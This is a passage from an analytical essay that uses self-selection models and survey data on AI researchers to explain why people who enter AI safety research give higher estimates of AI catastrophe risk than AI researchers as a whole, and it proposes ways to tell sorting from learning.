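where ρᵢⱼ is their correlation among all candidates and r is each trait's correlation with the index. Setting i = j gives the variance of a single trait among entrants, 1 − κrᵢ². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations turns it into a correlation.

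Animal and plant breeders know this shrinkage as part of the Bulmer effect, and *Response to genomic selection* reports that κ is usually between 0.7 and 0.9 in breeding. With an entry share of 1%, λ is 2.67, x is 2.33 and κ is about 0.90. Each of the four traits has a correlation of 0.5 with the index, so within the field the covariance between any two of them is −0.90 × 0.25 = −0.23 and the variance of each is 0.77. Any two favourable traits therefore have a correlation of about −0.29. The favourable trait for pay is low outside pay, so risk estimates have a correlation of about +0.29 with outside pay.

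The correlation can't get much stronger than this with four traits. If every entrant only just cleared the threshold, the traits would always add up to the same number, and the correlation between any two would be −1/3. The correlation also depends little on the entry share, and would be −0.26 if a tenth of candidates entered and −0.19 if half did. The number of traits matters more. With only two equally weighted traits, the correlation would be −0.82.

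Only large positive correlations among candidates would remove the effect. If every pair of favourable traits has a correlation of 0.2 among candidates, the correlation within the field is about −0.25. Better outside pay would then go with slightly less worry among candidates but more worry among researchers. With equal weights and an entry share of 1%, correlations within the field stay negative until those among candidates reach 0.7.

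The model predicts that the safety researchers who could earn most elsewhere will be the most worried, even if earning power has no relation to insight. A survey that found this pattern would therefore not show by itself that the most capable people understand the danger best. Critics should be equally careful if the people best suited to the work turn out to be the least worried, because Berkson's paradox would produce that pattern even if competence did not reduce worry.

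When selection into a sample depends on two variables, it can also substantially change the association between them. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) argues that researchers often accept that an unrepresentative sample gives the wrong averages, but mistakenly assume that it won't much affect the associations between variables.

### How the choice of sample can reverse the result

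The negative correlations appear only when the sample consists of people who passed the threshold. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* describes the same problem in depression research. Doctors and researchers classify people as depressed using the sum of their symptom scores, so a sample of depressed people is selected on that sum. This selection weakens the correlations between symptoms and can make them negative. Adding people without depression makes the sample more like the general population and undoes the distortion.

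A survey of AI researchers could mislead in the other direction if it recruited safety researchers and other candidates in equal numbers and analysed them together. The safety researchers are higher on every favourable trait, so combining the groups creates a positive correlation between traits. With the four independent traits, any two would have a correlation of about +0.25 in the combined sample, compared with 0 among all candidates and −0.29 among safety researchers. If such a survey found that worried people care more about the future, the only reason might be that the two groups differ on both traits.

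The correlations between traits within the field also depend on whether strength on one trait can make up for weakness on another. In simulated plant breeding, *Long-term comparison between index selection and optimal independent culling* found that selecting plants on a weighted sum of traits soon made the genetic correlations between those traits worse than separate cut-offs did. If safety research had separate minimum requirements for concern, talent and belief, and these traits were independent among candidates, they would stay independent among entrants. A correlation near zero within the field would therefore be hard to reconcile with selection on a weighted sum, but it wouldn't show that belief alone decides who joins.

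### Why low estimates survive

With four independent traits, the SD of risk estimates is only about 12% lower among people who enter the field than among candidates. If belief alone decided entry, it would be 69% lower. On the log-odds scale, with a candidate SD of 2, the field's SD would be about 1.76 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. *A Unifying Framework for Evaluating the Predictive Power of Genetic Variants* uses the same relationship, called the Pearson–Aitken formula, to calculate how much a measured part of disease risk varies among people who have the disease.

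The four-trait model predicts that some people in the field have low estimates. If the candidates' median estimate is 5%, about 6.5% of entrants would be below 5%, and about 0.7% would be below 1%. These people would have joined because they were unusually strong on the other traits. If people sorted on belief alone, nobody in the field would be below 85%.

The field also includes people with low estimates because so many candidates hold them. A candidate with a median estimate has a 0.36% chance of entering, compared with 6.3% for a candidate whose estimate is 2 SD higher, at 74%. But there are about seven times as many candidates near the median, so the field has only 2.4 times as many people near the higher estimate as near the median.

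The survey medians imply an even weaker role for belief. With a candidate median of 10%, an SD of 1.7 and a correlation of 0.24 between belief and the entry index, selection would reduce the SD of risk estimates by less than 3%. About 13% of the field would put the risk below 5%, compared with 33% of candidates. So the spread of estimates can easily rule out sorting on belief alone, but it is a poor way to distinguish a modest role for belief from none.

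Selection doesn't always narrow a trait's distribution. *Sharp bounds and testability of a Roy model of STEM major choices* (2017) cites Honoré and Heckman's proof that self-selection reduces inequality within a sector when skills have a log-concave distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Risk estimates roughly follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, and the normal distribution is log-concave. Long-term concern may have a distribution with very long tails, which would not be log-concave.

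Colleagues could also narrow the range by persuading one another after they join, so a fair test would use the estimates people gave when they entered.

### When safety jobs pay better

Suppose safety employers raise pay and hire more people, so that the share of candidates who enter the field rises from 1% to 5%. The entry threshold falls, λ drops from 2.67 to 2.06, and the shift in the average risk estimate falls from 1.33 to 1.03 SD. If the candidates' median risk estimate is 5%, the field's average falls from 43% to 29%.

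This happens because the newcomers did not need such strong reasons to join. The original 1% have an average belief 1.33 SD above the average for candidates, while the next 4% average 0.96 SD above it, or about 26% as a probability. On average, the newcomers also care less about the future, suit the work less well and have better offers elsewhere. Most of them are still far more worried than the typical candidate, but a survey might find that the field had become less worried even though nobody had changed their mind.

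Heckman shows that when a sector attracts people who are above average at its work, a higher price for their skill brings in less skilled workers. A 10% rise in the price therefore raises average pay in that sector by less than 10%. Autor notes that when a sector attracts people who are below average on a trait, newcomers raise the average instead. In safety research, one such trait is the pay people could earn outside the field. The first entrants could earn unusually little elsewhere, and higher safety salaries attract people who could earn more.

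How much pay must rise to have this effect depends on how much the other traits vary. In the earlier example with log traits, where concern varies most, halving the pay that everyone would give up raises the entry share only from 1% to about 1.65% and reduces the shift in the average risk estimate from 1.12 to 1.05 SD. For the entry share to reach 5%, the sacrifice would have to fall to about an eleventh of its original size.

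If higher pay attracts more applicants without creating more jobs, the effect on researchers' average risk estimate depends on whom employers prefer to hire. If they hire mainly for research ability, the average could fall even though the field is no larger.

### When outside pay becomes more unequal

The spread of outside pay has a separate effect from its level. If the standard deviation (SD) of outside pay doubles, the variance of the entry index rises from 4 to 7, because pay then contributes 4 and the other traits still contribute 1 each. Belief's correlation with the index falls from 0.50 to 0.38. At an entry share of 1%, the shift in the average risk estimate falls to about 1.01 SD.

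For someone studying beliefs, differences in outside pay act like noise in the decision. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) analyses people or options that pass a threshold on their true value plus a random error. It shows that more noise always lowers the correlation between the true value and the total, even if the error and the value are correlated. With four traits there is an exception, because greater inequality in pay selects for worry indirectly if worried people also tend to have poor outside offers. If the other traits are independent, the correlation between worry and poor outside offers must exceed about 0.5 for doubling the spread of pay to increase the shift in worry.

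A boom in AI pay would probably raise the typical outside offer as well as the inequality between offers. The higher level makes entry rarer, which increases the shift, while the wider spread reduces it:

| Change | Entry share | Shift in belief, in SDs | Field's average, from 5% (SD 2) | Field's average, from 10% (SD 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1.33 | 43% | 52% |
| Better safety pay | 5% | 1.03 | 29% | 39% |
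| SD of outside pay doubles | 1% | 1.01 | 28% | 38% |
| SD of outside pay doubles and entry halves | 0.5% | 1.09 | 32% | 42% |

Halving the entry share does little to offset the wider spread. The share would have to fall to about 0.06% before the shift returned to 1.33 SD. In this example, huge salaries at AI companies would therefore leave safety research mainly with people who have unusually little to gain from those salaries, rather than with only the most worried people.

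Greater inequality in outside pay also changes the correlations within the field. At an entry share of 1%, the correlation between risk estimates and outside pay rises from +0.29 to +0.40, because a researcher with an excellent outside offer must now have even more of some other trait to join. The correlation between risk estimates and long-term concern weakens from −0.29 to −0.15. A rise in safety pay alone has almost no effect on either correlation, so surveys taken before and after a change in pay could help show whether the level or the spread of pay mattered more.

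### When people care who their colleagues are

So far, each person's decision has depended only on their own traits. But somebody who thinks AI catastrophe unlikely may not want to work among people who think it likely, as the Samotsvety forecaster suggested when he described a dissident in a silly field. Henry and Sidorov (2020), in *Occupational Segregation in a Roy Model with Composition Preferences*, add this kind of motive to the Roy model to study why women are under-represented in mathematical occupations. In their model, people compare incomes in two sectors but also dislike being in a small minority, and they dislike it more the smaller the minority is.

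The same mathematics can describe worried and unworried candidates. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and 3% of the worried and 1% of the unworried would join if nobody cared about their colleagues. Let γ be the strength of the dislike of being outnumbered, divided by the spread of people's gains from choosing one sector over the other. In one version of the model, which assumes a particular shape for those gains, Henry and Sidorov obtain exact formulas. They give:

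| γ in both groups | Worried candidates who join | Unworried candidates who join | Unworried share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 3.25% | 0.75% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 3.67% | 0.33% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The field stays the same size, but a moderate initial difference grows until no unworried people remain. Preferences about colleagues would therefore raise the average risk estimate and remove the low estimates that the four-trait model predicts. This could happen even if people's risk estimates had no effect on how useful they thought the research was, because the estimates would still influence their decisions by determining whether they felt outnumbered.

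γ measures the strength of the social motive relative to the pay motive, so its value depends on pay. If people's gains from choosing one sector over the other became twice as spread out, and the shares who would join without the social motive stayed the same, γ would halve. A fall in γ from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the unworried share of the field from 8% to 19%. More unequal outside pay would then weaken sorting on belief both by lowering γ and by adding noise to the entry index.

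Henry and Sidorov show that if the preference is strong enough, two groups with identical earnings and tastes can still end up unevenly split. An equal mix is unstable because once a few members of one group leave, the rest have more reason to follow. They also find cases in which a small intervention, such as a quota, moves a sector from an extreme composition to a much more balanced one. In safety research, the field's average belief would then depend partly on who happened to join early, and recruiting a few sceptics might make it easier to recruit more.

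In their model, everyone in a group has the same preference about colleagues, and dividing researchers into worried and unworried is cruder than using a continuous risk estimate. Nobody appears to have measured γ for AI researchers, but a value of zero would be surprising, since safety researchers often work in small teams where everyone knows roughly what the others think.

### Telling sorting on several traits from sorting on belief

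The table below compares the two accounts. Unless a row lists other values, the candidate median is 5%, the SD is 2 and the entry share is 1%. "Several traits" means four independent, equally weighted traits. "Belief alone" means that belief is the only difference between candidates that affects entry, although they may all respond to a general rise in pay. If social preferences are strong, the field would look more like the right-hand account than its members' individual motives would suggest.

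An anonymous survey could measure the spread of risk estimates in a few minutes per person, but detecting a correlation of 0.29 within the field would be much harder. An 80% chance of a statistically significant result would require about 90 safety researchers, and probably more because questions about concern or talent measure those traits badly. If only 60% of the variation in each measure reflected the trait itself, the expected correlation would fall to about 0.17 and the survey would need about 250 people.

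Researchers also have to compare the correlation within the field with the one among candidates. In the earlier case where belief had no effect on entry, its correlation with each of the other three traits falls from 0.3 among candidates to about 0.04 among entrants. That drop is close in size to the drop from 0 to −0.29 when belief does affect entry, so its size alone doesn't show whether selection on belief is direct or indirect. To separate the two, researchers could follow people from before they choose a career, as suggested earlier, measure all four traits, and check whether the more worried of two otherwise similar candidates is more likely to enter.

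| What to measure | Several traits | Belief alone | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the field and candidates on the other traits | 1.33 SD on each, including lower outside pay | None, unless the trait correlates with belief | The same questions on concern, aptitude and outside pay for both groups |
| Spread of risk estimates | SD about 12% below the candidates' | SD about 69% below the candidates' | Anonymous estimates from both groups, ideally given at entry |
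| Low risk estimates | About 6.5% of the field below 5% | Nobody below 85% | The same estimates, including those of researchers who rarely speak publicly |
| Correlation between risk estimates and outside pay | About +0.29 in the field, against 0 among candidates | Close to 0 in the field, with the same sign as among candidates | Estimates and best outside offers for both groups, analysed separately |
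| Newcomers after better safety pay raises the entry share to 5% | Average of 26%, overlapping with earlier entrants | All between 59% and 85%, below every earlier entrant | Estimates at entry, with joining dates and pay offers |
| Effect of doubling the SD of outside pay at the same entry share | Shift in belief falls from 1.33 to 1.01 SD | No change | Repeated surveys of both groups, with pay offers for each year |

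## Surveys of risk estimates and other traits among AI researchers

Surveys have collected some of the data in that table, but nobody has collected all of it. Two surveys supplied the medians used so far, and two others measured attitudes, values and personality among safety researchers.

### What AI researchers in general believe

Katja Grace led the AI Impacts survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The 2024 round, with a median risk estimate of 10%, gives the best baseline. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. The older median of 5% comes from October 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part.

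Much of the median's doubling in fourteen months, from 5% to 10%, may be due to rounding. People tend to answer such questions with 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and rarely with 7%. In 2024, 51% of respondents across three wordings gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%. If a few people in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median might well have been 5% again. The mean rose by about two points, less than a tenth of the 23-point SD that Kauk gives for the 2023 answers. The newer baseline is still the one to use, but respondents' estimates have probably risen only slightly.

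Non-response is a bigger worry, because nine in ten of the people invited didn't answer. For the 2023 round, Korzekwa and the rest of the AI Impacts team found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could only compare groups they could identify, and nobody knows the risk estimates of people who never replied. Suppose the log-odds of researchers' risk estimates are normally distributed, and each extra SD makes a researcher 1.5 times as likely to reply. This would raise the respondents' average by ln 1.5, or 0.41 SD, without changing the spread. The median among everyone invited would then be about 5%, and explaining a field median of 25% would require a correlation between belief and entry of 0.39 instead of 0.24. If sceptics were more likely to reply, the error would go the other way.

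A worried researcher doesn't necessarily want to work on the problem. In the 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted more or much more safety research, though perhaps one in a hundred does any. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about other things. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% of AI Impacts' respondents had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

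The wording of a question can also change the answers by decades. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but gave 2098 when asked about the automation of every occupation. If beliefs about risk are as sensitive to wording as beliefs about dates, a single answer is a noisy measure of the beliefs a person acts on.

Newer figures are weak evidence. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article from Playtech, reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 34% said that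 a slower pace would make them most optimistic. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is almost ten points either way, so the difference wouldn't establish that opinion has moved even if the two surveys had asked the same question.

Other figures are not comparable, even though they look similar. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 international experts, consulted in late 2025, judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

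### The public and the AI industry

AI researchers also chose their occupation, so the baseline group is already self-selected. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) compared staff at the AI company Anthropic with US adults and found that 91% of staff and 39% of adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If expectations are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the staff mean is about 1.6 SD higher. That is more than twice the 0.65 SD gap in risk estimates between leaders of work on existential risk and AI researchers.

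It is unclear how much of that gap existed before the staff were hired, but some of it plausibly comes from their experience of the technology. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut a task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59% of the staff. Sacher and colleagues found that people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was about equally strong in both groups. So the two groups disagree much more about what AI will be able to do than about how that would affect jobs.

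Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts and 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, a gap of about 1.1 SD on the same assumptions. Most safety researchers have probably been selected twice, first into AI, which seems to favour optimists, and then from AI into safety, which favours the worried. If so, their views would differ less from the general public's than from those of the people they studied AI with.

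### Leaders of the field and the question of a gate

The field median of 25% comes from a survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, run by its organisers in February 2026. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. The mean was 34%, the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

The lowest answer, 5%, is half the median AI researcher's estimate. If people needed some minimum risk estimate to enter the field, and these leaders are typical of it, that minimum can't be higher than 5%. About two-thirds of AI researchers would meet it, so the requirement can't explain why only one in a hundred enters the field.

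It could still explain much of the gap in beliefs. The table below compares the answers with several simple accounts, for candidates with a median of 10%, an SD of 1.7 and an entry share of 1%. "Weak pull" means that belief has a 0.24 correlation with the entry index. "Low gate" means that nobody below 5% enters and that belief otherwise has no effect.

| Account | Median | Middle half | Below 5% |
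|---|---|---|---|
| Summit answers | 25% | 14–50% | None of 59 |
| Belief alone | 90% | 87–93% | None |
| Weak pull | 25% | 10–50% | 13% |
| Low gate | 19% | 10–36% | None |
| Low gate with a weaker pull (0.15) | 25% | 12–47% | None |

A model in which people sort on belief alone fits the survey answers badly. With weak sorting, it matches the median, because I chose the correlation to do so, and it also matches the upper quartile, but it predicts that about eight of the 59 respondents would have answered below 5%.

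Nobody did. A low gate fixes this, and by itself it moves the median two-thirds of the way from 10% to 25% on the log-odds scale. Adding a correlation of only 0.15 closes the rest of the gap.

This fit deserves limited trust because it uses two adjustable numbers to match a handful of figures from 59 people. The gate may also have nothing to do with careers, because the organisers of a summit on existential risk are unlikely to invite somebody who puts that risk at 1%. The question covered every cause, so someone who put AI at 3% and everything else at 2% would also have answered 5%.

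When the organisers published the survey results, one critic objected that they had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of ideas, given them memos by central members of that cluster, polled them, and then presented the answers as the views of the field's leaders. He guessed that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser agreed that attendees were selected this way, but said many had probably answered before reading the memos.

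Another critic listed groups that he thought a gathering like this might miss, including campaigners for a pause in AI development, people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee thought that about half of the listed groups were decently represented. Pause campaigners and people around the Institute tend to give very high estimates and academics lower ones, so leaving out all three would narrow the spread, but it isn't obvious which way it would move the median. A third commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms but don't expect very capable systems soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and wouldn't attend such a summit. Some of the sorting by belief therefore occurs when people choose which field to identify with.

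The organisers also asked when attendees expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Attendees who expected AGI later tended to give lower risk estimates. The correlation was −0.25 among 59 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to just above zero. If expecting AGI soon and expecting catastrophe each had a correlation of 0.24 with the entry index, Berkson's paradox would have weakened the correlation between AGI dates and risk estimates slightly, from about −0.29 among candidates to −0.25 among attendees.

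Although respondents gave high risk estimates, only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth of fourteen. This suggests that p, the risk estimate, and m, the share of the risk that a person expects their own work to remove, are separate traits.

### A survey with seven safety researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has the most useful comparison of traits other than risk estimates. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale of 1 to 5. Field drew the statements from objections that AI researchers raised in interviews with Vael Gates.

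A selection differential is the entrants' average minus the candidates' average, in standard deviations. The table uses academics as a stand-in for the candidates and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the whole sample.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | −1.43 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | −1.24 |
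| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | −1.01 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | +0.99 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | +0.85 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | +0.67 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | −0.49 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | +0.35 |
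| Safety work often slows progress | 2.14 | 2.29 | −0.13 |

These differences are big, but they come from very few people. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh (for example, 1.57 is 11/7 and 1.29 is 9/7). The published group shares of 66.3%, 16.3%, 9.3% and 8.1% can't be shares of 111 people, but they match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. So there were apparently eight safety researchers, seven of whom rated the statements. The academics' averages are consistent with 55 respondents.

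With groups of seven and 55, the 95% margin of error on each difference is about 0.8 SD, so the difference on "risks are overstated" could be anywhere from −0.6 to −2.2 SD. At an entry share of 1%, that range implies a correlation with the entry index of between 0.24 and 0.84, which is consistent with the weak relationship in the summit data but also with a much stronger one. If one safety researcher had answered 5 instead of 1, the difference would have shrunk by half an SD.

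Most of the seven probably also came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship. Field recruited safety researchers through the fellowship, which also funded the survey, and people who spend a summer on the same programme are likely to pick up each other's views.

The statement about moral patients (beings whose welfare matters in its own right) is the most interesting one for the Roy model. Agreement with it had little correlation with the other beliefs in the survey, and it has no obvious bearing on whether AI will kill everyone. Safety researchers still agreed with it more than academics did, by 0.85 SD, though the margin of error is almost as large as the difference. If the difference is real, the field attracts people with unusual moral views as well as unusual forecasts, as expected if entry depends on several traits.

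### Separating direct from indirect selection

In 1983, the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a method for identifying which of several correlated traits natural selection acts on. If long-legged animals survive a drought more often, the reason may be their leg length or their larger body size. The method regresses survival on all the traits together. Each coefficient, called a selection gradient, gives the effect of one trait with the others held fixed.

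Entry to an occupation can take the place of survival. Let Δ be the column of selection differentials and R the table of correlations among candidates. The gradients are

β = R⁻¹Δ.

The formula for the shifts was Δ = λ(q) × Rw / √(wᵀRw), so multiplying Δ by R⁻¹ gives a vector of gradients proportional to w, the weights in the entry index. In the earlier case, belief had no effect on entry but had a correlation of 0.3 with each of three traits that did, and the field's beliefs shifted by 1.39 SD. The gradient for belief would be exactly zero in that case, because its weight in w is zero.

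For two traits the calculation is short. If their differentials are Δ₁ and Δ₂ and their correlation is ρ, the gradient for the second trait is

β₂ = (Δ₂ − ρΔ₁) / (1 − ρ²).

Take the beliefs that risks are overstated and that AGI is too far away, and reverse the signs so that disagreement counts as positive. The differentials are then 1.43 and 1.01, and the gradients depend on how strongly the two beliefs go together:

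| Correlation between the beliefs | Gradient for "not overstated" | Gradient for "not too far away" | 95% margin on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.70 | ±0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.39 | ±0.9 |
| 0.7 | 1.42 | 0.02 | ±1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.25, expecting AGI fairly soon seems to draw people into safety research independently of worry. At 0.7, it has no effect of its own, and its association with worry accounts for the whole difference of 1.01 SD. In every row, the margin of error is larger than the gradient for "not too far away". The margin also grows with the correlation, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* describes the belief about AGI's distance as highly correlated with other beliefs.

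R should describe candidates, so the correlations in the survey's appendix, which pool everyone, are not quite right for it. Including seven people who differ from the rest on both beliefs adds roughly 0.1 to the correlation between those beliefs, even if they are unrelated within each group.

A survey of two beliefs with the same balance of groups would need about 76 safety researchers and 600 academics to detect a gradient of 0.39 with 80% power at a correlation of 0.5. The four traits in the Roy model have six correlations among them, and Field's statements don't measure outside pay or long-term concern. If a survey leaves out a trait that affects entry, the gradients of the traits that correlate with it absorb its effect. In the case where belief had no effect on entry, a survey that measured belief alone would give it a gradient of 1.39.

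### Values and personality

A 2024 survey by AE Studio, an organisation interested in neglected approaches to AI alignment, came closer to measuring long-term concern. It covered about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and about 250 effective altruists who didn't do technical alignment work. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The anonymised data are public.

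Over 70% of the combined sample discounted the future very little. But the questions asked people to choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, and someone willing to wait for the larger sum may not care at all about the year 3000. The effective altruists also gave their opinion of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be a priority. Only about 25% agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. Long-term concern evidently varies a lot even in a community known for it, which fits the assumption that it strongly influences which occupation people choose. However, answers on a five-point scale can't confirm the very wide spread used in the earlier example.

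The alignment researchers scored higher than the general population on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. They were less agreeable and less conscientious than the effective altruists, each by about a third of a standard deviation based on the reported test statistics. They also placed less moral weight on compassion and more on liberty. So if the field recruits from effective altruism, it doesn't seem to take the most compassionate members.

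These comparisons do not give a selection differential, because neither the general population nor a group of effective altruists is the candidate pool. Openness may be just as high among machine learning researchers who never consider safety. AE Studio also recruited almost all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. This offer appeals mainly to people who care about charity, so it may have raised the compassion scores.

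Most of the alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. In Henry and Sidorov's model, people avoid occupations in which they would be outnumbered, and candidates can only act on what they think people in the occupation believe. If researchers in the field wrongly think their colleagues expect AGI soon, outsiders may too, and some will stay away from a field where many people share their views.

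Nobody appears to have published the correlation between long-term concern and risk estimates among AI researchers, within the safety field or outside it. With four equally weighted independent traits, the model predicts a correlation of −0.29 within the field. A sample as large as AE Studio's could detect that if the questions measured both traits well.

### Selection and learning look alike

Lande and Arnold's method assumes that somebody measured the traits before selection acted on them. The surveys above measured them afterwards. For people who stay in the field, the gap in average risk estimates today is

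gap now = gap at entry + (change among researchers since − change among candidates since).

A survey taken today measures only the left-hand side, and departures also affect the result. If researchers who become less worried tend to quit, the average risk estimate rises even if nobody who stayed has changed their mind.

In Field's survey, respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) were less likely to think the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than people), 15% thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may stem from unfamiliarity with this literature, but these differences could also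 arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read it.

The survey also included an experiment, which is better evidence on this point. Field randomly assigned respondents to read either an excerpt by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner warning about technology, or a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed the second rating, or about 22 for each text, so a comparison of two texts could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 SD or more in how much people's ratings changed. The effect of reading a passage for less than five minutes is also weak evidence about the effect of working in the field for years.

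If veterans are more worried than newcomers, that doesn't show that the work makes people more worried, because selection can produce the same pattern. In the earlier example where better pay raised the entry share from 1% to 5%, the original researchers' risk estimates averaged 43% and the newcomers' averaged 26%, even though the work hadn't changed anyone's estimate.

It's also hard to say when a person enters the field. Someone might read about AI risk on a forum for three years, raise their estimate from 5% to 30%, and then take a safety job. In the Roy model, this is selection, since they held the higher estimate when they chose the job, even though reading about the subject changed their mind.

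Training programmes could help measure learning directly, because they reject many applicants who are nearly as strong as those they accept. An organiser could ask every applicant for a risk estimate, ask again a year later, and compare the changes among people just above and just below the cut-off. If changes in log-odds over a year have a standard deviation of 1, about 63 people on each side would give an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.5, which would raise a 10% estimate to about 15%. Rejected applicants who find safety jobs elsewhere would make the effect look smaller than it is.

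## Interviews on what would make AI researchers take up safety work

Surveys can measure researchers' traits, but not how researchers weigh them when offered safety work. The closest look at that decision comes from 97 interviews that Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, held with AI researchers in February and March 2022. According to the project's *Interviews* page, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to two leading machine learning conferences and found the other five through recommendations. The interviewees' median age was 30, and about two-thirds worked only in academia.

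Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates put two arguments to the researchers and asked what they thought. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Gates also asked the researchers when AGI would arrive, whether they had heard of AI safety, and whether they would work on alignment.

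Two people tagged the interview transcripts with common responses, though one of them did most of the tagging and nobody systematically checked it. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) is based on these tags. Anyone who called an argument valid at any point counted as accepting it, even if they also called it invalid, as at least 18 people did with the first argument.

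The interviews took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Of the interviewees who expected AGI, 40% thought it was 50 to 200 years away, and most of the sample had never heard of AI alignment. Those figures are surely out of date. The relationships between traits may have changed less, but nobody seems to have repeated the interviews.

### Belief and willingness

Of the 51 people who gave a usable answer about working on alignment, three already did, 13 were interested and 35 said no. Gates (2023), in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, concluded that willingness had little relation to agreement with the risk arguments. Among people who answered both questions, 32% of those who accepted the alignment argument were interested or already doing the work, compared with 31% of those who didn't accept it. For the shutdown argument, the figures were 34% and 25%, but the second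 is based on only eight people.

The interviews may understate the weight of belief in the entry index, which appears to be almost zero. Gates tended not to ask about willingness when people had rejected the arguments or thought AGI would never come, to avoid frustrating them. The sceptics who were asked were probably the more open-minded ones, which would hide a real association between belief and willingness. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the missing answers. It treats acceptance and willingness as cut-offs on two normally distributed variables and gives the correlation between those variables.

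| People with no answer about working on alignment | Willing, among those who accepted the alignment argument | Willing, among the rest | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 32% | 31% | 0.03 |
| All counted as unwilling | 22% | 10% | 0.30 |
| Counted as unwilling only if they didn't accept the argument | 32% | 10% | 0.47 |

The bottom row may be the most realistic. Gates had a reason not to ask sceptics the question, whereas many of the people who accepted the argument may not have been asked simply because Gates used the question less often in the early interviews. Sampling error is also large, with a 95% margin of about 29 percentage points on the difference in the top row. The correlation of 0.24 implied by the survey medians would have produced 36% and 22%, and detecting that gap reliably would take nearly 400 answers.

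So the interviews are consistent with belief having anywhere from no weight to substantial weight in the choice to do safety work. They count against the idea that researchers sort into safety work on belief alone, since four people who didn't accept the alignment argument were still interested in working on the problem. But accepting the argument is not the same as having a high estimate of the risk. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

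Gates describes believing that AGI is possible as roughly a prerequisite for concern about AI risk. Nobody who thought AGI would never come was interested in alignment work, but only about five such people answered the question about their interest.

Roy's villagers all knew about both hunting and fishing, but many AI researchers don't know about safety work. Among interviewees who answered, 37% of those who had heard of AI safety were willing to take it up, compared with 10% of those who hadn't. Only 41% of the whole sample had heard of alignment. If only those people could enter the field, and awareness were unrelated to belief, an overall entry share of 1% would mean that 2.4% of them joined. With four independent traits, the shift in the average risk estimate would then be 1.17 SD instead of 1.33. Awareness probably does select slightly for belief, since Gates found that people who had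 heard of the field were somewhat more sympathetic to its arguments.

### Skills and current research

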